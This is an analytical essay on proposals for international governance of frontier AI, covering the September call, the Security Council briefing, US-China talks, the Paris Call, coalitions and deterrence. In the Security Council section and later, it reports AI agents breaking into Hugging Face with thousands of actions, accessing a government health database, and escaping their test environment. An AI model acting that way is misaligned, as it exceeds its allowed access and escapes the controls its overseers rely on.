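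## Do governments want such an agency, and what do they prefer instead?

By late September 2026, leaders or ministers from 21 countries had asked UN members to consider an international body for frontier AI. The body they described was close to an inspectorate and would have no power to punish anyone. The United States, where many of the leading developers are based, rejected global governance of AI. China spoke in favour of stronger rules and more international cooperation.

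### The September call

In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September, representatives of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission asked companies to test models before release and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crossed a capability threshold.

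Such an institution would make rules and help detect violations. It would also have to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold before the meeting can start. The states at the meeting would then choose what to do, much as they do when the IAEA reports a breach, and the call does not oblige them to act.

The signatories included Germany, Canada and Australia, but also Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 21 countries had signed by the next day. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

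Without the United States and China, the institution would have few frontier developers to inspect. The signatories have one strong means of pressure, the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML, but they did not suggest using it.

### What the Security Council heard

France, which held the Security Council's rotating presidency in September, called a meeting for the 23rd, the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) explains that France considered the subject part of the Council's work because AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. If the Council accepted that reasoning, it could one day use its Chapter VII powers against an AI project, but the September meeting was only a briefing.

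Recent incidents made the subject hard to dismiss. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents carried out about 17,600 actions over five days when they broke into Hugging Face in July. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

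Four guests briefed the Council, and their requests differed more than their warnings did:

- Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted licences for frontier AI, a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting incidents. He rejected the companies' argument that competition forces them to hurry. "The race is not a law of nature," he said.
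- Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reports, and secure channels for sharing new vulnerabilities.
- Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common tests and a way for states to verify one another's commitments.
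- Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, suggested making companies share full records of what their agents do.

Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Delangue also warned against basing decisions about AI on science-fiction imagery. That is a fair objection to the name "Turing Police", but the break-in at his company was real, and the records he asked for would help an inspectorate.

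Altman's requests were milder than OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an authority that could inspect systems and restrict their deployment. But he told the Council that "labs in San Francisco alone" should not make the most important decisions, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Of the four, Amodei came closest to asking for international inspections. None of these requests included a way to punish a state that refused to cooperate.

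Governments were further apart. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states to write rules together within the UN and set up a global system for governing AI. His British counterpart, Ed Miliband, said that governments could not leave public protection to technology companies. Britain plans to make AI central to its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to broker a global agreement there. The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and India, so Britain could bring together more of the important governments than the September call did. However, the group cannot enforce what its members agree.

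Russia wanted each state to decide for itself how to keep AI under human control (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). Its representative added that international talks should be between governments and proceed by consensus. An IAEA for AI would be hard to create on these terms, because its inspectors would have to apply international standards inside a country, and under a consensus rule any government that disliked the plan could block it.

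### Washington, Beijing and the talks between them

The United States has consistently opposed governing AI through international bodies in 2026. At a summit in New Delhi in February, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He argued that AI could not bring a better future under "bureaucracies and centralised control". In June, the State Department's Jacob Helberg called the White House "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but was open to working with allies on particular security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards* (2026).

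Kratsios repeated the objection at the Security Council, warning that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". He also said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* reports that he wanted governments to build their own expertise and institutions, and to use international cooperation to share best practices.

The Trump administration would rather set standards by selling American technology. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* identifies this aim in the administration's AI Action Plan and an order on AI exports, both from July 2025. If most countries run American models on American chips, they also adopt American rules. In the plan, the administration accuses international bodies of promoting "burdensome regulations" and of coming under growing Chinese influence.

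This objection is partly right. A UN agency would give China and Russia a say over rules that American companies would have to follow, and a rival could use slow procedures to hold back the leading country. But the American approach includes no reliable way to find out what a Chinese laboratory is training. Countries that buy Chinese technology or use open-weight models could also ignore American standards.

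China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai. But China could support an international organisation and still refuse to let foreign inspectors into its military data centres, and an agency would need that kind of access to reassure the United States.

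President Trump and President Xi have begun to discuss AI directly. Trump hosted Xi at the White House the day after the Security Council meeting. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The Center on International Cooperation calls this a narrow deal.

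A channel for incidents cannot show whether either country is complying with a limit on training, because the countries have not agreed on one. It could still prevent a serious mistake if, as in RAND's exercise, Washington did not know whether China or a rogue AI was behind an attack. A quick message from Beijing that it had lost control of a system might help settle the question. But Beijing would find it hard to make the message credible, since a government that had ordered an attack could say the same thing.

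Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026). Even a written promise would be hard to check, because an inspector cannot easily tell from a weapon's software whether an officer will really consider its advice.

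### The Paris Call

On 9 November, governments and companies signed a joint declaration in Paris. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites the September call and the Security Council meeting as groundwork. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The United States, China, Google and Meta are not on the list.

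The signatories agreed to develop a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, and to publish non-sensitive test results. They want faster alerts about serious incidents and will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories also recognised that people can strip safeguards from open-weight models, but asked only that developers acknowledge the problem while preserving the benefits of publishing weights.

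Developers' most practical promise is to have a way to stop any model operations within their control, including during training and internal use. OpenAI's Control Room already does this for its research machines. The promise would be more valuable if outsiders could test the shutdown method, but outside evaluation is required only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Developers can also interpret the promise "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which may allow them to continue as before.

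CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris Call lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The criticism is accurate, because the text has no deadlines, no limit on training and no penalty for breaking a promise. It relies on national authorities to set and oversee safety standards, so each government would have to pass and enforce its own laws. Supporters can reply that the declaration brought Britain, France and Japan together with several countries behind the September call, and that companies might not have signed anything stricter.

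### The UN timetable

Interest in AI at the UN has grown quickly. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's main debate in September, compared with five statements four years earlier. According to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, the Assembly had already created two bodies in August 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel can explain evidence to governments, and has since published an account of how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment, but it cannot demand evidence from a company.

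On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks, supported by independent oversight, within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). One year is very short for a treaty. The chemical weapons inspectors began work in 1997 after decades of negotiation. But a first agreement on incident reports and common tests might be possible within a year.

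Guterres's term as Secretary-General ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the plan. Argentina nominated Rafael Grossi, who runs the IAEA, for the post. He knows the strengths and limits of an inspectorate, since Iran has kept his inspectors away from its bombed nuclear sites. Any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a candidate, so anyone who campaigned for a powerful AI agency would have risked an American or Russian veto.

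Some people who favour a role for the UN oppose a new agency. Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, argues that AI's problems differ too much between fields for one body to handle them all well. He would update existing institutions instead. This approach makes sense for AI in aircraft or medicine, where regulators already understand the hazards, but it leaves a gap for general-purpose models. The OPCW, for example, has no right to see their test results.

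| Initiative | Making rules | Licensing | Detecting | Judging | Coercing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September call | Common standards | None, but testing before release | Verification and shared incident reports | Decides when a model crosses a threshold | None |
| Paris Call | Common testing methods; national safety standards | Left to governments | Tests, alerts and whistleblowers | Left to national authorities | None; developers promise to be able to stop their own models |
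| US–China talks | "Guardrails", still undefined | None | Notice of incidents | None | None |
| Guterres's framework | Yes | Undecided | Independent oversight | Undecided | Undecided |

### A coalition led by the United States

At the G7 meeting in June 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a US-led coalition to govern the most capable models. Belfield's plan for an allied partnership goes further, because the members would eventually train frontier models together.

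The best argument for a coalition is that it could start soon and still have real power. The United States and a few allies control the most important steps in making advanced chips. They already share intelligence and trade heavily, and they would not need Russia's or China's consent. Members could pass the same rules, let national regulators license companies, and refuse to sell chips to anyone who broke them. A coalition could thus perform all five functions of policing without first creating a world agency.

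Part of the foundation already exists in Pax Silica, which the United States launched in 2025 to secure supplies of chips, raw materials and other AI inputs. Fourteen countries have joined, including Japan, South Korea and India, according to the Norwegian government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*. The initiative's aims concern supply, innovation and the protection of sensitive technology, so members would have to add safety rules before it could govern frontier models.

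Such a coalition could offer chips to countries without frontier developers if they accepted its rules, as under Belfield's chips agreement. China would probably face tighter restrictions, which might slow its developers but would also give it more reason to build its own chip industry and hide its progress. The coalition could not inspect Chinese data centres, so it would have to rely on intelligence and the threat of further controls.

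After the June export controls on Anthropic's models, the coalition's members would also want protection from the United States, its leader. Allies might reasonably refuse to join unless they had a vote on such decisions and the rules applied to American companies and the American military. If Washington accepted those conditions, the coalition would start to resemble the international bodies that Washington says it rejects.

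Amodei's proposals at the Security Council could work alongside a coalition. Allies might adopt strict rules among themselves and seek a narrower agreement with other countries, starting with biological weapons. China could at least sign the narrower agreement, though this would not settle who may train the next generation of models.

### A network of national institutes

Several national AI safety institutes work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 under a different name. The signatories in Paris want it to help make tests and their results comparable between countries.

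A network has several advantages over a new agency. It can begin joint work without a treaty, and its members already employ people who understand the models. An institute can share a testing method with a foreign partner without handing over a company's weights or training secrets. Countries can also cooperate in pairs. On 12 November, Britain and Norway agreed to work together on computing power, defence, AI security and international governance, according to the UK government's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

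Common tests would help any stricter system that came later, such as Belfield's agency, because governments must agree on what they are measuring before they can agree on a limit. If an American and a Japanese institute test the same model and reach different conclusions, it is much better to find out why in a workshop than during an international crisis.

The network can supply detection and some expertise for making rules. It cannot force companies to submit models, and it cannot find unreported training runs. A state outside the network loses access to joint work but faces no penalty. Such a state can usually still read the published methods, which helps if it wants to improve safety and does no harm if it doesn't.

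### Rules written by the industry

Stan (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight and now plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers.

The case for self-regulation is stronger than its reputation suggests. The companies understand their models better than officials do. When a new danger appears, they can change a rule within weeks and apply it in every country where they operate. They also have a reason to care about their rivals' safety, because the public and legislators may blame the whole industry for one company's accident.

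FINRA would be hard to copy, though. American law requires most stockbroking firms to join it, and it can fine them or ban them from the business. A government commission supervises it and approves its rules. Without similar legal backing, a private AI authority could expel a company but not stop it from training models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would also help judge their own conduct, and they might benefit from strict standards if smaller competitors could not afford to comply.

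In October, the White House and several leading companies published a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which outlines a path towards self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes it as a positive step in many ways but adds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. A voluntary scheme has the least effect on the developer that others worry about most. Chinese companies would remain outside an American authority unless they chose to join, and so would anyone who modified a published model.

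Rival companies may also struggle to agree on slowing down. A company that announces a pause loses customers to the others, and an agreement among all of them to pause may break competition law. Bengio told the Security Council that companies could slow down if they wanted to. Each can do so alone, but a government could make it much easier by setting the same limit for all of them.

### Deterrence by sabotage

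In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang set out Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. The sabotage could start with spying and covert interference, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres. They recommended building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

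This approach needs no treaty, inspectors or trust, and it applies to every state, including those that would never join an agency. It also works as fast as an AI project might require. A government that considers international law powerless against a superpower may find it the most realistic option.

Sabotage can coerce, but it performs almost none of an enforcement agency's other functions. Governments have no agreed rule to apply, and each judges for itself whether another has gone too far. Only a few states could carry out sabotage against a superpower. The rest would have to hope that the strongest powers judged correctly, even if the data centre they attacked belonged to a company that served the weaker states' hospitals.

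Deterrence would be safer with some of an agency's features. With an agreed limit, each side would know which projects could provoke an attack, and inspections would reduce the chance that someone bombed an ordinary data centre by mistake. MIRI's draft treaty combines deterrence with both. Even governments that would never give an international body the power to punish them may therefore have a reason to create an inspectorate.

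### What governments disagree about

Governments disagree first about how serious the danger is. Bengio called it "real and imminent", while Kratsios treated AI progress mainly as something to encourage. The incidents of 2026 support Bengio's claim that agents can escape their developers' controls, but they do not show that a catastrophe will follow. A government that expects more incidents like these can reasonably prefer better security and faster reporting, while one that expects an uncontrollable superintelligence needs a way to stop training before anyone has proof of the danger.

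Verification is another source of disagreement. A treaty would give the United States more information about China than it has today if it could reliably check China's data centres, but without reliable checks it might end up restraining only itself. Chips that could do much of the checking remotely may not be ready until late 2028 or later. Governments could reduce this uncertainty by funding the research and trying out inspections on each other, but a government that sees no prospect of a treaty has little reason to do either. The lack of verification can therefore both contribute to the lack of a treaty and result from it.

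Some who accept the danger also disagree about whether to wait for an agency that includes everyone. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe without controls is 3% each year, with two percentage points coming from developers in a possible coalition and one from everyone else. The coalition would begin after one year and halve its members' share, reducing the total to 2%. A global agency would take five years to set up but would halve the whole risk, to 1.5%.

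Over ten years, the yearly risks add up to 3 + (9 × 2) = 21 points with the coalition and (5 × 3) + (5 × 1.5) = 22.5 points with the agency. The two totals become equal only after 13 years. If governments started with the coalition and moved to the agency after five years, the ten-year total would be 3 + (4 × 2) + (5 × 1.5) = 18.5 points.

This assumes that the coalition does not make outsiders more dangerous. If it led China to race harder and doubled the outsiders' share to two percentage points, the yearly total would return to 3% and the coalition would achieve nothing. The coalition might also delay the agency by convincing China that the rules were designed to keep it behind. To avoid this, the coalition could publish the conditions for China to join and apply the same limits to its own members from the start.
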